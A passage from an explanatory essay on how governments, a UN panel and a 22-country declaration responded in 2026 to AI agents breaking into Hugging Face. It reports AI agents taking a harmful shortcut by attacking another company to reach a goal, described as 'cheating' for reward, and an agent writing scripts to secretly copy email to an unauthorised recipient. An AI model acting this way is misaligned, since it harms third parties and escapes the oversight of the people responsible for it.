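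Here the brief relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm could be severe or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay protection. The Italian news article *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, from TecnoAndroid, took the message to be that governments should not wait for scientists to explain exactly how such incidents happen.

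Much of the brief fits the panel's mandate because it leaves ministers free to choose any policy. For example, the panel described incident reporting in aviation and medicine as an existing practice that AI developers could adapt. It also noted that civil liability can make companies pay for unsafe conduct, but that courts would struggle to decide what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover.

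The precautionary principle is harder to reconcile with a non-prescriptive mandate, because how much evidence a government should require before acting is a value judgment. The panel indicated in its brief which way governments should lean on this evidence dilemma, but it recommended no law and left them to choose the measure. A government could follow the principle by requiring tests before release, making companies buy insurance, or keeping agents out of hospitals for a year.

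Many readers probably encountered a more prescriptive version of the UN panel's report. Digital Trends wrote that the panel "wants" activity logs, monitoring, kill switches and tighter limits on agents' tools. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. The panel's own press release contributed to this impression by quoting a member who said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

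Some critics thought the brief gave too little weight to ordinary law. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They thought the panel shifted the blame from the company to a machine by saying the agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward. They also thought the company's liability was reason enough to act, without a disputed theory about losing control of AI.

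The panel had anticipated part of this criticism, stating that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which followed from deliberate corporate choices. Liability is also a good response to this incident, because everyone knows whose agents attacked whom. It would work less well if the damage exceeded what a company could pay, or if nobody could trace an agent to its developer. But the critics are right that the panel influenced the debate by selecting the case. If its first brief had been about chatbots and mental health, the headlines would have been different when world leaders arrived in New York.

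### Twenty-two countries on the same day

On 21 September a group of countries also declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Reports differ on how many took part, with 22 in enikos.gr's *AI* (a Greek account based on Politico), 21 in The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), and 20 plus the European Union in Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). The declaration was open to further signatures, which may explain some of the difference.

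Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the initiative. The signatories cited the attack on Hugging Face and wanted companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and consider creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems passed certain capability thresholds, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian report. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow or pause AI development.

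This was much more specific than the Paris statement or the Delhi declaration, but the most important countries were missing. Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France did not. According to The National, the UN panel's July report put 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves at most 10% for all the signatories together. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to leave this open so that countries would not reject the idea only because the UN was involved.

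The UN panel's brief is very unlikely to have caused the declaration, because the signatories must have agreed on their text before the brief came out. They could have seen a draft, but there is no public evidence that they did. The Safety Report is a more plausible influence, since it had described capability thresholds and independent tests in February. But these ideas could also have come from elsewhere, since companies had been using thresholds in their own safety frameworks since 2023 and SB 1047 would have required outside audits.

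Taking part in the Safety Report also does little to explain which governments signed, though the sample is small. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names China, France, India and Japan among the countries that nominated advisers, and none of them signed. Finland, which helped lead the initiative, is not named as a nominator, though the European Union is. The incident was public everywhere, so it cannot explain why some governments signed and others did not. A country's relations with Washington and its hopes for its own AI industry may matter more.

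### Before and after the break-ins

Governments made more specific proposals after the summer's incidents than after the February report, but created no binding international duties after either.

| Date in 2026 | Event | New binding duty for companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Second edition of the Safety Report | |
| February | Delhi declaration | No |
| 6–7 July | Geneva dialogue | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
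| 21 September | UN panel's brief and the declaration on human control | No |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | No |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | No |

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council, and Bengio attended. Two days later, after a visit by President Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the voluntary White House accord, six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI risks.

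Some of this activity would have happened without the incidents. World leaders come to New York every September, and the Security Council had already debated AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. Trump and Xi were meeting for the third time in less than a year and had many other matters to discuss. Mesazhi also connects the debate to calls by leading AI executives for slower development. The executives were partly reacting to the incidents, but a company may have commercial reasons to ask for rules that also bind its rivals.

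The content of the proposals is better evidence that the incidents mattered, because a channel for AI incidents and shared incident reports are natural responses to an actual attack on another company. The change in US policy is the strongest evidence. In February the US government refused to support one scientific report and voted against the body that would write another. In September it agreed to talk to its main rival about AI risks and asked its own companies to accept outside auditors. It did not return to either scientific body, and there is no sign that either persuaded it.

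In November an independent panel of experts, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, assessed the whole period in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Stanford University hosts the study, which reviews the state of AI every five years. The panel found that governance was fragmented and increasingly framed as a matter of national security, with little agreement among states on its direction, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. *L'intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi*, an article on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it, adds that the panel thought summits, declarations and agreements in principle had brought only limited progress toward legally binding commitments.

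That judgment fits the table, but it applies a demanding standard, because a summit could change what governments measure, or whom they contact after an accident, without producing a treaty. Governments can also ignore the criticism in AI100, because AI100 is itself a scientific assessment without enforcement powers.

More incidents followed. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The newspaper used the UN panel's definition of loss of control to explain the wider problem. At the summit in Barbados that month, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework. By early December, governments had not agreed on the international institution that the signatories of the September declaration wanted them to consider.

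### Did the reports prepare governments for the incidents?

One interpretation is that governments acted because of the incidents rather than the reports. The timing supports this, because Bengio described the danger from agents to ministers in February and governments reacted in September, after that danger had led to an attack with a known victim. If the warning had been enough, some governments would probably have proposed compulsory tests or incident reporting for agents in the spring. The American turnaround does too, since that government had rejected the scientific bodies but still acted after the incidents.

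The other interpretation is that the reports gave governments ideas and experts that they used once the incidents created an opening. In that case, the lack of action in the spring proves little, because Kingdon's theory predicts that prepared ideas go unused until an event prompts action. The UN panel is the clearest example. Governments had appointed its members five months before the break-in, so the panel could assess the incident in about two months. Without it, the UN would have had to find experts, agree on their mandate and check their conflicts of interest while the story was in the news. Appointing the members had taken nearly six months after the General Assembly created the panel.

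Singapore's behaviour also fits this interpretation. Its minister discussed the Safety Report with Bengio in February, and the country signed the declaration in September. But Singapore had worked on AI safety for years and might well have signed anyway.

Both interpretations can be true, because one mainly concerns when governments acted and the other what they proposed. The evidence on timing is fairly strong, since these events probably would not all have taken the same form in September if the agents had stayed inside their test environment. The evidence on content is weak because, although governments proposed measures that the Safety Report had described, they could have found the same measures in company documents, earlier bills or the public reports on the attack. The UN panel's speed shows that experts were ready to help, but it does not show that a government changed a decision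 because of them.

### Documents that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be dated drafts of the September declaration. If Finnish officials had written a memo in April that proposed compulsory tests for AI agents and cited the Safety Report's findings, the report would have influenced their plans before the incident, even if Stubb needed the incident to win support from other countries. If the earliest memo dated from late July and cited only accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, the Safety Report would deserve little credit. Finland and Norway both have broad laws on public access to government documents, though they can withhold some diplomatic papers.

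The UN panel could show who received its brief before 21 September. If Stubb's office had a draft of the brief in August and the declaration changed afterwards, the brief might have influenced the declaration even though both appeared on the same day.

For the United States, historians would need officials' comments on the Safety Report's draft and the internal advice on whether to endorse it. If officials objected to particular findings, the content mattered more than the dates suggest. The briefing papers for the talks with China and for the White House accord would be more revealing still, because American negotiators may have used the Safety Report's evidence on agents even though their government had refused to endorse the report. If they did, a search of the published texts would miss that influence.
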